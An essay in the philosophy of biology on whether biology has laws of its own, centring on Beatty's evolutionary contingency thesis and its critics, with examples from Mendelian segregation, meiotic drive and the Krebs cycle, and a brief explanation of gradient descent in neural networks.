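# Whether Biology Has Laws: Evolutionary Contingency, Mechanistic Explanation and Trained Neural Networks

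## What a law of nature is, and why biology is a test case

A law of nature, in the traditional philosophical sense, is a true, universal, empirical generalization that holds by natural necessity and not by accident. Newton's law of gravitation is a standard example. Some biological generalizations are also called laws, such as Mendel's law of segregation and the Hardy–Weinberg law, but philosophers of science disagree about whether any of them are laws in this sense. *Natural Law and Universality in the Philosophy of Biology* (Reutlinger, 2014) reports that most philosophers of biology think fundamental physics has universal laws without exceptions, while biologists rely on generalizations that hold only under special conditions.

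John Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, argued that biology has no laws of its own, because every generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been otherwise. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, argued that neurobiologists and molecular biologists have little use for universal laws and instead explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, the parts and activities organized so that they regularly produce it.

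Philosophers once asked whether biology had laws as a way of asking whether it was a legitimate science, as Brandon (1997) recounts in *Does Biology Have Laws?* Few people doubt its legitimacy now, and Kim (2012), in *Against Laws in the Special Sciences*, argued that every science apart from fundamental physics lacks laws and is no less a science for it. The question still matters because it affects how far biologists can generalize from a finding. A physicist who has measured Planck's constant accurately need not measure it again somewhere else, but, as Brandon points out, a biologist who has measured how strongly natural selection acts on the plants in one field has to measure it again in the next, because the result may well differ. If biology had laws, one well-studied case could support a conclusion about all the others. Without laws, each extension of a finding to a new species or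 environment needs its own evidence, and predictions are only as good as that evidence. It would also be puzzling how biology explains events, since on one very influential account, explaining an event means deriving it from a law.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

The argument needs only a little biology. A gene is an inherited stretch of DNA that affects an organism's traits. Sexual organisms carry most of their genes in pairs, one from each parent, and a gamete (a sperm or an egg) gets one member of each pair. According to Mendel's law of segregation, half of an organism's gametes carry one member of a given pair and half carry the other. A mutation is a change in a gene, and it is random in the sense that its chance of occurring does not depend on how useful it would be. Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in inherited traits that affect how many offspring they leave.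 Variants that lead to more offspring become more common over the generations, and others become rarer. Random drift is change in the frequency of genes by chance alone, as when a flood drowns more white-flowered plants than red-flowered ones. It matters most in small populations.

The question about laws also arises for neural networks, which a different process shapes. A neural network is a computer program that consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does, and nobody writes them by hand. Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and gradient descent repeatedly changes the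 weights by a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. For a single weight w and a loss L, one step is

w(new) = w − η · dL/dw

where dL/dw is the slope of the loss at the present weight and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Suppose that L = (w − 3)², that w starts at 0 and that η is 0.1. The slope is −6, so the first step takes w to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, and the next step takes w to 1.08, and so on toward 3, where the loss is zero. In a large network the same step changes billions of weights at once.

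### What makes a generalization a law

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, insisted that a law must be true, not just strongly supported by evidence. Their example is Bode's formula for the distances of the planets from the sun, which fitted the astronomical data of the 1770s but turned out to be wrong when astronomers discovered Neptune. On their view, the formula had never been a law, even when astronomers had good reason to think it was.

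"Every apple in this basket is red" has the universal form "all A are B" and may well be true, but nobody would call it a law. Hempel and Oppenheim thought this was partly because it refers to a particular basket. They proposed that a fundamental law contains only terms that can be defined without referring to a particular object, place or time. This allows "warmer than" but excludes "lunar" and "medieval". Kepler's laws of planetary motion still count as derivative laws, because they follow from more general ones. Hempel and Oppenheim also accepted "All robins' eggs are greenish-blue" as lawlike, meaning that it would be a law if it were true.

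The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that biology failed at this point. Smart's *Can Biology Be an Exact Science* uses the example that albino mice always breed true. If "mouse" means a member of a certain line of descent on Earth, the generalization implicitly refers to Earth. If it means anything with the right features, wherever it lives, there is little reason to believe the generalization, since nobody has examined any mouse-like animals on other planets. Philosophers of biology have since changed their minds about what a species is, but Marc Lange (1995) notes that they have nearly always kept Smart's conclusion.

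On the traditional conception, a law also has to be empirical, meaning that it takes observation, and not just logic or mathematics, to find out whether it is true. Not everyone accepts this requirement. Hempel and Oppenheim let purely logical truths count as laws, so long as the laws in an explanation, taken together, have some factual content. Sober (1997) reports that Beatty and Alexander Rosenberg, another critic of biological laws, both require laws to be empirical. Sober does not, because he thinks the models that govern evolution can be known a priori, by mathematics alone. The requirement matters for the Hardy–Weinberg law, according to which gene frequencies stay constant from one generation to the next in an infinitely large population whose members mate at random, with no mutation, migration or selection. Brandon remarks that anyone who has derived the law knows that it is fairly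 simple mathematics. On that reading, the traditional conception disqualifies it as a law, even though it is useful.

None of this yet separates a law from a sufficiently sweeping coincidence. Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, offers the observation that no river, past, present or future, is a river of Coca-Cola. That is presumably true, it covers the whole history of the world, and it is no law. The best-known illustration is a pair of sentences that van Fraassen took over, with changes, from Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel:

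- All solid spheres of enriched uranium are less than a mile across.
- All solid spheres of gold are less than a mile across.

The sentences "No sphere of gold is a mile wide" and "No sphere of uranium is a mile wide" are probably both true. (Beatty uses a hundred metres and Brandon a kilometre, but the exact size doesn't matter.) Both have the same grammatical form, and neither mentions a particular place or thing. But uranium has a critical mass, above which a chain reaction runs away, and a sphere of it would blow itself apart long before it was a mile wide. Physics allows a mile-wide sphere of gold, but none exists, presumably because there is not enough gold in any one place. So the uranium sentence is a law, or at least a consequence of laws, and the gold sentence is an accident. The uranium sentence has natural necessity, which means that exceptions to it are physically impossible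 and not merely absent.

In practice, the sign of natural necessity is that a generalization supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen in cases that never occur. If a hundred-metre ball of some other material were enriched uranium, it would cease to exist. But nobody would infer from the gold sentence that the ball would shrink if it were gold. Many philosophers treat support for counterfactuals as the ultimate test of a law. Beatty thinks natural necessity is more basic, which seems right, since people draw the uranium inference only because of what they already believe nature precludes. The test still matters outside philosophy. We believe that an ordinary match would light if someone struck it, but only because we take nature to be regular in certain ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* points out.

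Natural necessity is weaker than logical necessity. "All fathers are male" cannot be false, given what the words mean, so no experiment bears on it. The uranium sentence could be false without contradiction, because one can coherently describe a world where uranium is stable in any quantity. Similarly, in van Fraassen's example, one can work out that an inverse-cube law of gravity would allow no stable solar system. Most philosophers therefore hold that laws are logically contingent. A minority disagree, some because they think repelling like charges is part of what it is to have a charge, so that the law could not have been different. The word "contingent" can cause confusion in the debate about biology, where it usually means more than this. When Beatty calls a biological generalization contingent, he means that it also lacks natural necessity.

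Natural necessity may not really be a kind of necessity. Lange objects that if it only means following from the laws, one could just as well invent a "necessity" that belongs to everything that follows from the fact that George Washington was the first President of the United States. Van Fraassen concludes from such difficulties that philosophers should give up the category of law altogether. Beatty finds these criticisms persuasive but continues his argument anyway, because he holds that laws, whatever they are, must be more than contingently true, and that biology's generalizations are only contingently true.

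The remaining criterion concerns evidence. John Stuart Mill noted in 1843 that one experiment by a trustworthy chemist persuades us that every sample of a new substance will behave the same way, whereas one credible report of a grey crow would outweigh every sighting of a black one. Nelson Goodman made the same point about a century later. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to think other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think the others are. Goodman concluded that only lawlike statements receive support from their instances. Brandon, who restores this criterion to the list, observes that both writers took their lawlike examples from physics and chemistry and their accidental ones from biology.

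This is probably the weakest item on the list. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, imagine a room of a hundred men in which the first fifty to answer all turn out to be third sons. Surely one should then be more inclined to expect that the next man is a third son too. How much a few instances establish depends on what else one believes, and Mill and Goodman both accepted that we learn only from experience which generalizations to trust on a small sample. Brandon's point about biology still holds, because we have learned from experience that samples of a metal are alike in whether they conduct, while populations of plants differ in how selection acts on them.

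### Explanation by covering laws

The definition of a law matters for Hempel's model of explanation, which philosophers call the covering-law model, because the model requires every explanation to include laws. Hempel and Oppenheim treat an explanation as a deductive argument. Its premises are general laws (L₁, L₂ and so on) and statements of particular conditions (C₁, C₂ and so on), and its conclusion, E, describes the event to be explained.

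They begin with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The particular conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury and that it has just gone into hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when they get warmer, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The behaviour follows from these conditions and laws. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks into the extra room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did and rises.

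Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the derivation needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. An explanation that meets these conditions would have served as a prediction if someone had had it before the event, and Hempel and Oppenheim think this is what makes explanation worth having. They count "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at speed" as incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. An accidental generalization cannot serve as one of the required laws. The fact that all the apples in a basket are red does not explain why one of them is red.

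One of Reutlinger's candidates for a biological law is Bergmann's rule: within a species of warm-blooded vertebrates, the races that live in cooler climates tend to be larger. Suppose a zoologist cites this rule and the climate to explain why the northern deer of some species are bigger than the southern ones. The conclusion does not follow, because the rule describes only a tendency and these deer might have been an exception. Without the words "tend to", the conclusion would follow, but the premise would be false, since the rule has many exceptions. Hempel and Oppenheim knew of statistical laws, which give the percentage of cases in which something happens, but left them out of their analysis, and Bergmann's rule does not give a percentage anyway. If every distinctively biological generalization has the same problem, then on the covering-law model biologists can explain things only with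 laws borrowed from physics and chemistry.

Brandon takes this as a reason to revise the philosophy rather than the biology, because evolutionary theory has perhaps more explanatory power than any other theory in the history of science. That choice seems right. Brandon proposes keeping the strict meaning of "law" and dropping the idea that explanation requires laws. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, also drops this idea and asks instead whether a generalization is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under a relevant range of changes.

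The covering-law model also has problems unrelated to biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel assumed that laws are just regularities that meet further conditions acceptable to empiricists, which rule out any unexplained notion of necessity. Fred Dretske objected that a mere regularity cannot explain its own instances, because deriving "this F is G" from "every F is G" explains no more than deriving Q from "P and Q". He concluded that laws must be something other than generalizations. In neurobiology and molecular biology, Machamer and colleagues find that the traditional notion of a universal law has "few, if any, applications", and they instead explain a process by the activities that turn one stage into the next.

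## Beatty's argument that biology has no laws of its own

Beatty calls his claim the evolutionary contingency thesis. Its core is that every distinctively biological generalization describes a contingent outcome of evolution. Step by step, the argument against biological laws runs as follows:

1. Every generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry (or follows from them, given the starting conditions) or is distinctively biological.
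2. A distinctively biological generalization holds as widely as it does because of evolution: because of mutation, natural selection, drift and similar processes.
3. Nothing in nature guarantees that these processes had to produce the generalization, or that they will preserve it.
4. So a distinctively biological generalization lacks natural necessity, even if it is true.
5. A law of nature has natural necessity.
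6. So no distinctively biological generalization is a law of nature.

Anyone who thinks biology has laws of its own must reject one of the premises. Premise 5 comes from the traditional definition of a law, and some philosophers would loosen it. Most of the argument's claims about biology are in premises 2 and 3.

Premise 1 allows that some laws hold for all organisms. No animal will ever evolve that escapes Newton's laws of motion, but that does not make them biological laws. Beatty also leaves open whether physics has laws, since its generalizations might depend on the history of the universe. The word "distinctively" is harder to define. Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, notes that assigning every mathematical truth to mathematics would oddly imply that biologists who build mathematical models of evolution are not doing biology.

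### How evolution makes a generalization true

One of Beatty's examples is the generalization that humans are relatively hairless. Biologists disagree about why. Some think that body hair harboured ticks and lice that spread disease. Others think that it trapped heat once our ancestors walked upright and exposed less skin to the sun, or that it became unnecessary once they had evolved some 2.5 million sweat glands. Darwin attributed hairlessness mainly to the choice of mates. On all these accounts, hairier people left fewer descendants, and the generalization became true because its exceptions died out. Max Delbrück compared natural selection to a professor's assistant so eager to please that he throws away any data that conflict with the professor's theory.

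Hairlessness is hardly a fundamental matter, but the Krebs cycle is. This is a loop of eight chemical reactions that cells use to get energy from acetyl groups, two-carbon fragments of sugars and fats. A carrier molecule, oxaloacetate, picks up an acetyl group to form citrate. In the following steps two carbon atoms leave as carbon dioxide, the cell captures energy, and the carrier forms again. One can generalize about this in two ways:

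- In the presence of certain enzymes, at suitable temperatures, citrate turns into isocitrate, isocitrate into the next compound, and so on round the loop.
- In aerobic organisms (those that use oxygen), the metabolism of carbohydrates includes the eight steps of the Krebs cycle.

The first generalization describes a chemical reaction, and it would be true even if no organism had ever made the enzymes. The second is that a large class of organisms does make them, which depends on genes that evolution can change. Hans Krebs, who established the steps of the cycle, spent his last years trying to explain why it is so widespread. He argued that the alternatives yield less energy. For example, a shorter series of reactions could oxidize acetic acid without a carrier, but the cell would get less ATP, the molecule it uses to store energy. This argument relies on natural selection, which isn't needed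 to explain the first generalization. Chemistry still helps explain the second, but Beatty counts a generalization as biological if explaining it also requires evolutionary reasoning.

The second generalization also has exceptions. Beatty cites the glyoxylate shunt, which skips the steps between isocitrate and succinate. *Degradation of Exogenous Fatty Acids in Escherichia coli* explains that when the gut bacterium *E. coli* has only acetate or fatty acids to live on, the full cycle would turn all the incoming carbon into carbon dioxide and leave none for building amino acids. The shunt prevents this by bypassing the two steps that lose carbon.

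This exception is slightly awkward because *E. coli* also has the full cycle and needs the shunt for foods that are not carbohydrates. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, are a clearer case. They lack the enzyme that normally begins the conversion of 2-oxoglutarate into succinate, and biologists long thought that their cycle was incomplete. According to *Recent Advances in the Photoautotrophic Metabolism of Cyanobacteria*, at least three other routes can fill the gap, and one well-studied species has the enzymes for two of them. So evolution has produced workable alternatives to the eight standard steps.

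### Mendel's law and meiotic drive

Beatty argues that even Mendel's law of segregation is contingent, though it seems a better candidate for a law because it covers all sexual organisms and much of evolutionary theory rests on it. The way an organism forms its gametes is itself a trait that depends on genes, some of which contribute to a 50:50 split while others bias it. Beatty concludes that the prevalence of the 50:50 split needs an evolutionary explanation, just as hairlessness does. The explanation is not obvious. The biologist Graham Bell reported in 1982 that many of his colleagues found it easier to imagine conditions that would favour unequal segregation than conditions that would favour Mendel's ratio. If Mendel's law is contingent, so is the Hardy–Weinberg law, which biologists derive from it.

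Biologists now know part of the mechanism behind equal segregation. Developing sperm remain connected by bridges through which they share proteins and other products of their genes. *Genetically-biased fertilization in APOBEC1 complementation factor (A1cf) mutant mice* explains that this sharing makes genetically different sperm more alike, so that none has much advantage over the others. However, some gene products stay mostly in the cell that made them, so a gene can give the sperm that carry it an advantage.

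Geneticists use the term meiotic drive for cases in which a stretch of DNA gets itself into more than its fair half of the working gametes. When Beatty wrote, drive was known but seemed exotic. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, conclude that it is more common, and occurs in more branches of life, than biologists had supposed. Researchers have found it in plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals. The best-studied cases work in very different ways:

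- In maize, an abnormal version of chromosome 10 moves quickly to the end of the dividing cell that will become the egg. Plants with one copy pass it to about 70 to 83% of their offspring instead of half.
- In house mice, males with one copy of a variant of chromosome 17, the t-haplotype, pass it to 90 to 100% of their offspring. Their sperm without the variant are malformed and swim poorly.
- In the fungus *Podospora*, some genes make both a toxin that spreads to all the developing spores and an antidote that stays in the spores with the gene. The other spores die.
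- In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so that more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this happen, because a second gene, *Nmy*, silences *Dox* and restores equal numbers of sons and daughters.

A driving gene can spread even if it harms its carriers, because it reaches more than half of their offspring. Its spread then favours any gene elsewhere that suppresses it. Edvalson and Larracuente (2025), in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, describe the result as a cyclical arms race. In these flies, the suppressor *Nmy* evolved as an altered copy of the driving gene *Dox*, and the 50:50 ratio of X to Y holds because *Nmy* suppresses *Dox*.

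Drive is also easy to miss. Presgraves and colleagues point out that an experimenter will overlook it if it is weak, if a suppressor silences it, if it affects a chromosome with no visible marker, or if the driving gene has already spread through the whole population, leaving no competing version. In *Drosophila*, researchers have identified more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes and only one on the other chromosomes. Some of this difference has biological causes, but some surely arises because a family of daughters is easy to notice. Edvalson and Larracuente say that how common drive is remains an open question.

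Mendel's law is still a good guide in ordinary cases. Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, reconstructed which version of each chromosome segment had gone into each of 41,189 sperm from 25 men. The results closely matched fair coin tosses, at individual places in the genome and overall. This is good evidence about those men, though the study would miss a driver that is rare in the population or one that acts in eggs.

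Nobody has yet definitively identified a driver in humans, but there is a recent hint of one. In *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 76,445 people in Utah family trees and found one male line, spanning seven generations, with 60 sons among 89 children. Chance produced a bias that strong in only about one in 700 simulated families of the same size. The line remained an outlier after a correction for the number of lines tested. But the only evidence is the recorded sexes, and nobody has examined the family's DNA or sperm.

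Beatty's argument hardly depends on how common exceptions are. A single one makes "all sexual organisms segregate their genes 50:50" false, and even without any, the possibility of one would show that the ratio lacks natural necessity. The newer findings make premise 3 much more concrete, because biologists can now describe the genes that overturn Mendel's ratio and, in some cases, the genes that restore it. These points leave open whether the law could be saved by writing the right conditions into it.

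### Weak and strong contingency

According to Beatty, nature fails to guarantee biological generalizations in two senses. A generalization is contingent in the weak sense if it may stop holding when the conditions that made a trait general change. It is contingent in the strong sense if the same starting point, under the same selection pressures, can lead to different outcomes.

The fruit flies illustrate weak contingency. Presgraves and colleagues report that the gene family that includes *Dox* occurs only in *D. simulans* and its two closest relatives, a group about 250,000 years old. So equal transmission of X and Y was presumably the rule in these flies' ancestors, broke down when the driver appeared, and returned with the suppressor, all in a short time by evolutionary standards. Hairlessness is also weakly contingent. If selection favoured it because of heat or lice, those circumstances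 could change.

But weak contingency alone does not rule out biological laws. If a given set of circumstances always led to the same trait, then "in these circumstances, organisms evolve this trait" might be a law, even though the circumstances change. Beatty needs strong contingency to exclude such laws, and it is the reason he calls biological generalizations "highly" contingent.

Strong contingency has two main sources. The first is random mutation. Two populations with the same needs may get different mutations, or the same ones in a different order. The second is functional equivalence. Several structures may do the same job equally well, so selection need not favour the same one each time. Random drift is another source, but Beatty deliberately gives it little attention. He wants to show that selection, which biologists often contrast with random mutation as the orderly part of evolution,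 has contingent outcomes too.

Beatty's main example comes from Darwin's 1862 book on orchids. Darwin thought that the many species of orchid had descended from one original form and had all faced the same problem of getting insects to carry pollen between plants. At least at first, the same range of insects was available to them. Yet different parts of the flower came to entice or trap insects in different species, and even where the same part changed, it often worked quite differently. The only general result was cross-fertilization. Beatty compares selection to Rube Goldberg, the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines for simple tasks, because nobody would expect Goldberg to solve the same problem the same way twice, even with the same materials.

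The orchids are good evidence of functional equivalence, because all the contraptions work, but weaker evidence of strong contingency. Nobody watched the ancestral orchids diverge, so Darwin had to infer that they faced the same circumstances. Besides, once two lineages differed slightly, they no longer shared a starting point. Later differences between them may therefore show only that different starting points lead to different outcomes, which a believer in laws can accept. To rule this out, one would have to start several populations from the same state and let them evolve under the same conditions. Stephen Jay Gould imagined doing this for the whole history of life, and biologists have since done it on a small scale with living populations.

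Not every trait is like the orchids' flowers. In *Pregnancy and the Possibility of Biological Laws*, Franklin-Hall writes that pregnancy has evolved independently as many as 140 times, and argues against Beatty that some generalizations appear to hold across the lineages that have it, though with exceptions. If the same arrangements keep appearing, evolution is more constrained in these cases than the orchids suggest. Beatty grants that some biological generalizations are more contingent than others, and says that his short statement of the thesis may be misleadingly simple on this point.

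### What biologists argue about

Beatty also argues indirectly from the way biologists disagree. In many fields they accept several theories of the same subject, each true of some cases, which Beatty calls theoretical pluralism. The resulting disputes are about "relative significance", roughly the share of cases each theory covers.

Gene regulation is an example. In *E. coli*, a protein blocks the genes for digesting lactose until lactose is present. Biologists once hoped that this mechanism, the lac operon, would explain how all organisms switch genes on and off. They then found other mechanisms, and the question became how widely each one applies. Beatty lists similar disputes about ageing, the origin of species, the evolution of sex and the way the immune system produces so many different antibodies.

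He contrasts this with a rule of Newton's, that one should as far as possible assign the same causes to the same effects. Newton's own examples include breathing in humans and in animals, and the fall of stones in Europe and in America. Someone who follows the rule looks for one theory of speciation, while many biologists expect to need several. Beatty thinks that the contingency thesis explains their attitude. If evolution can solve the same problem in different ways, one should not expect a single account to cover all the cases. The thesis in turn gains some support from explaining how biologists behave, as a scientific hypothesis does from the phenomena it explains. He took up the same theme in *Why Do Biologists Argue Like They Do?*

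One might answer that biologists have several theories only because they have not yet found the right one. The philosopher David Hull argued similarly that biologists should push a single definition of species as far as it will go, because the evidence will eventually show if it is wrong, whereas people who are content with several definitions may never find the one that works. Beatty admits that this argument is hard to counter. He replies that scientists should choose their methods based on what they know about the world, and that what they know about evolution gives them little reason to expect a single answer.

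Sober's more direct objection is that physicists also argue about relative significance, even though physics has laws. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Carrier. According to the law of free fall, a body near the earth's surface falls with constant acceleration if no force other than gravity acts on it. A parachutist doesn't falsify the law by falling differently, because air resistance also acts on the parachutist and so the law's condition isn't met. To predict how a feather will fall, a physicist has to assess the relative significance of gravity and air resistance.

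Sober finds the same pattern in one of Beatty's own cases, the dispute over the neutral theory of molecular evolution. Motoo Kimura, who proposed the theory, held that much of the change in DNA and proteins results from drift and not from selection. Whether this is true of a particular gene depends on the product of two quantities, the effective size of the population, N, and the selective advantage of the gene, s. If

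Ns ≪ 1

If the product Ns, the population size multiplied by a gene's selective advantage, is much smaller than 1, the gene is effectively neutral and drift determines its fate. For example, a gene might give its carriers an advantage of one part in ten thousand. In a population of 100, Ns is 0.01, and the advantage makes almost no difference. In a population of a million, Ns is 100, and selection dominates. Nobody in the dispute denies this. They disagree about how often Ns is small in nature, and the answer could be entirely contingent even if Kimura's model is true. The model may not be a law in Beatty's sense, since it is largely mathematics, but the dispute about it is not evidence that biology lacks laws.

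Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, shows that this reply does not cover every case. Biologists need several theories for two reasons. Sometimes several causes act at once on the same outcome, as gravity and air resistance act on the feather, or selection and drift on the frequency of one gene. At other times each cause has its own domain. The lac operon regulates some genes in some organisms, other mechanisms regulate others, and no single mechanism or combination operates everywhere. The parachutist is an example of causes acting together, so the comparison does little to explain away the dispute over gene regulation, where the evidence for Beatty's view is better.

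Disputes among biologists are not strong evidence for the contingency thesis. Some laws of physics also have restricted domains, a point Mitchell reports Carrier making about different kinds of superconductor. The way biologists argue also depends partly on what their teachers told them a law was. A biologist who has learned to look only for bold, universal laws may fail to recognize a more modest one. The disputes fit the contingency thesis, but they would probably occur even if it were false, so the thesis has to rest mainly on the evidence from evolution itself.

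The disputes may have practical value in any case. Kovaka and Novick, in *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*, observe that biologists rarely settle them. They think the disputes can teach biologists more about what a process can do, but can also leave them less able to say which process produced a particular result. Deaven, in *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology*, is more optimistic and argues that they help scientists predict new cases. If most known examples of a phenomenon have a certain cause, that is some reason, even without a law, to expect the same cause in the next one.

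### Rosenberg's argument from multiple realization

Alexander Rosenberg reaches almost the same conclusion as Beatty by another route, though he makes an exception for the theory of natural selection itself. In *Reductionism in a Historical Science* (2001), he starts from the fact that biologists mostly classify things by function. A wing is whatever has the function of a wing, whether it consists of feathers or of skin. A function, on his view, is an effect for which natural selection has favoured a trait. Selection depends only on effects, so if two structures do a job equally well, the organisms that have them leave equally many offspring, and both structures can persist. Rosenberg therefore says that selection is blind to structure. Over time, the things that share a function come to differ more and more in their physical make-up, which philosophers call multiple realization.

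Rosenberg argues that there are no laws of the form "all F are G" where F is a functional kind such as wing or gene. If G is a physical structure, the law fails because things with the same function have no interesting structure in common, only properties such as mass that many other things also have. If G is another function, all Fs would need to share a further effect for selection to act on, which is very unlikely because physically different things usually have different effects.

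*On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001) applies this to the generalization that all genes consist of DNA. Biologists had to amend it to "DNA or RNA" after discovering viruses with RNA genes. Prions, the misshapen proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape by converting other proteins. Rosenberg takes them to show that hereditary molecules need not be nucleic acids. This last step is open to doubt, since one could just as well say that a prion is not a gene. The number of ways to realize a function depends on how broadly one defines the function and which physical differences one counts. Camera-like eyes, for example, differ in many details, but they all form an image with a lens.

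Rosenberg was replying to the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who doubted that multiple realization is common. He answers that even when all the realizations are alike, evolution will in time make them differ. Butterflies' eyespots, for instance, draw birds away from more vulnerable parts of the body or mimic an owl's eyes. If birds get better at telling eyespots from eyes, selection will favour butterflies with some other defence, such as a bad taste, and then birds that can cope with that. Rosenberg argues that every generalization about a functional kind will eventually acquire exceptions. He adds that the phrase "other things being equal" might save a generalization in physics, which has only a few forces to allow for, but not in biology, because there is no such limit on the countermoves that competing species may evolve.

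Beatty uses functional equivalence to argue that evolution could have produced something else, whereas Rosenberg uses it to argue that the things evolution did produce are too varied to fall under a law.

Sober's reply addresses an earlier version, in a 1994 book where Rosenberg claimed that natural selection has made life so complicated that we will never find any biological laws, even if some exist. Sober answers with the example of fitness, an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce. A fit zebra, a fit dandelion and a fit bacterium presumably have little in common physically, and hardly any property can be realized in more varied ways. Yet biologists know a great deal about fitness in general. For example, according to R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, the rate at which fitness increases in a population at a given time equals the additive genetic variance in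 fitness at that time. This variance is roughly the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the separate effects of individual genes. Biologists can use the theorem without a list of all the physical ways of being fit.

Sober also doubts that multiple realization counts against laws. Suppose a biological property P has many physical realizations, and the laws of physics ensure that each one brings about some realization of another property, Q. Then whatever has P must also have Q, however many realizations there are. Rosenberg accepts that chemistry has laws even though chemical properties depend on physical ones, so he needs to explain how much complexity would rule out laws.

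This seems to refute the claim that variety alone prevents us from finding laws. It is a weaker objection to the 2001 argument, which holds that the members of a functional kind share no further property that a law could describe. Fitness may be a special case, because it is defined by reproduction and its consequences for a population therefore follow mathematically, unlike those of wings or eyes. Sober concedes that Fisher's theorem, stated precisely, is a mathematical truth, and that attempts to state a law of evolution precisely always seem to produce such truths. Beatty and Rosenberg both attribute the lack of empirical laws to the nature of evolution, but Sober suggests another possible cause, the strategies biologists have adopted for building models.

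## Whether adding conditions turns a biological generalization into a law

The philosophers Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky defended Mendel's law against Beatty by appealing to its conditions. Any law can be written in the form "if A, then B", and an organism without B makes the law false only if it has A. Similarly, a parachutist's slow descent doesn't refute the law of free fall, because that law applies only when there is no air resistance. The maize plants and mice that pass on one chromosome far more than half the time may therefore not be counterexamples to Mendel's law, because they may not meet its conditions.

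Beatty accepts the distinction and asks what A is. In the usual formulation, A is being a sexual organism. Maize plants and mice are sexual organisms, so they make the law false. The law would be merely inapplicable to them if A were replaced with a narrower condition that excludes them, but Beatty complains that Sober and Ereshefsky never specified one. The condition must also leave the law empirical, as laws are supposed to be. "Sexual organisms that segregate their genes fairly segregate their genes fairly" has no exceptions, but we can know it without studying any organism.

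Adding the phrase "other things being equal" leads to the same problem. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright pointed out that people who use it usually mean that other things are just right. Specifying what "right" means would require a list of every evolutionary change that might upset Mendel's ratio, and Beatty doubts that anyone could write one. Without the list, the law is only the claim that segregation is 50:50 except when something makes it otherwise. The conditions therefore have to be specific, and defenders of biological laws have looked for them in the environment and in the genes.

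### Conditions that name the selection pressure

One could restrict a generalization to the circumstances in which natural selection would favour the trait. Sober calls such statements source laws, because they give the source of the selection pressure. For Mendel's law, the circumstance might be widespread overdominance, in which organisms with two different versions of a gene do better than those with two copies of the same version. Some biologists have proposed that 50:50 segregation helps a population keep this advantage. The restricted law would be that where overdominance is widespread, sexual organisms segregate their genes 50:50, because selection removes those that do not. Unequal segregation in a population without overdominance would then not be an exception to the law.

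Bergmann's rule, that the races of a warm-blooded species tend to be larger in cooler climates, already has roughly this form. The usual explanation is that a larger animal has less surface for its bulk and so loses heat more slowly, which matters more the colder it gets. For example, a cube with sides of 1 metre has 6 square metres of surface and a volume of 1 cubic metre. A cube with sides of 2 metres has 24 square metres of surface and a volume of 8 cubic metres, or 3 square metres per cubic metre. Biologists explain Allen's rule, that races in cooler climates have shorter ears, tails and bills, in the same way.

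Both rules have many exceptions, which Beatty attributes to functional equivalence. An animal can also keep warm by growing thicker fur or feathers, or by burrowing, and biologists such as Ernst Mayr have long explained exceptions to Bergmann's rule this way. In these cases, the cold created pressure to save heat, but a different trait evolved. Specifying the selection pressure cannot remove these exceptions, because strong contingency is the possibility of different outcomes under the same pressure. To defend Mendel's law or the generalization about the Krebs cycle by this method, one would have to show that no other solution was available.

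A defender might instead claim only that animals in cold climates evolve some way to save heat. That claim probably has fewer exceptions, but only because almost any method that works would satisfy it. It adds little to the physics of heat loss except that animals that freeze to death leave no descendants.

### Conditions that name the genes

David Hull suggested in 1974 that the best candidates for biological laws are generalizations about how genes produce traits. In his scheme, any organism with a certain genetic make-up will develop certain characteristics if it lives in a certain range of environments and undergoes certain biochemical reactions. Mendel's law would become the claim that organisms with the genes for forming gametes in the Mendelian way segregate their genes 50:50 in suitable environments. If evolution eliminated those genes, the law would have nothing to apply to, but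 it would not be false.

Beatty agrees that such laws may be possible but thinks they would be hard to formulate. The same gene can have very different effects depending on which other genes are present, and those genes evolve too. For example, many biologists think that as selection accumulates genes that enhance a beneficial gene, the beneficial gene can become more dominant, meaning that a single copy has more of its full effect. In the fruit flies with the driving gene *Dox*, "males with *Dox* father mostly daughters" was presumably a good generalization until the suppressor evolved. A law of this kind would have to mention every gene that could interfere, and the best way to be sure none is missing is to trace the whole chemical path from the DNA to the trait.

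At that point, Beatty sees no compelling reason to call the result biological. It describes a chain of chemical reactions, even if they involve DNA and enzymes. Stating the conditions more exactly makes us surer that evolution will never produce a counterexample, but it also makes the law look more like chemistry.

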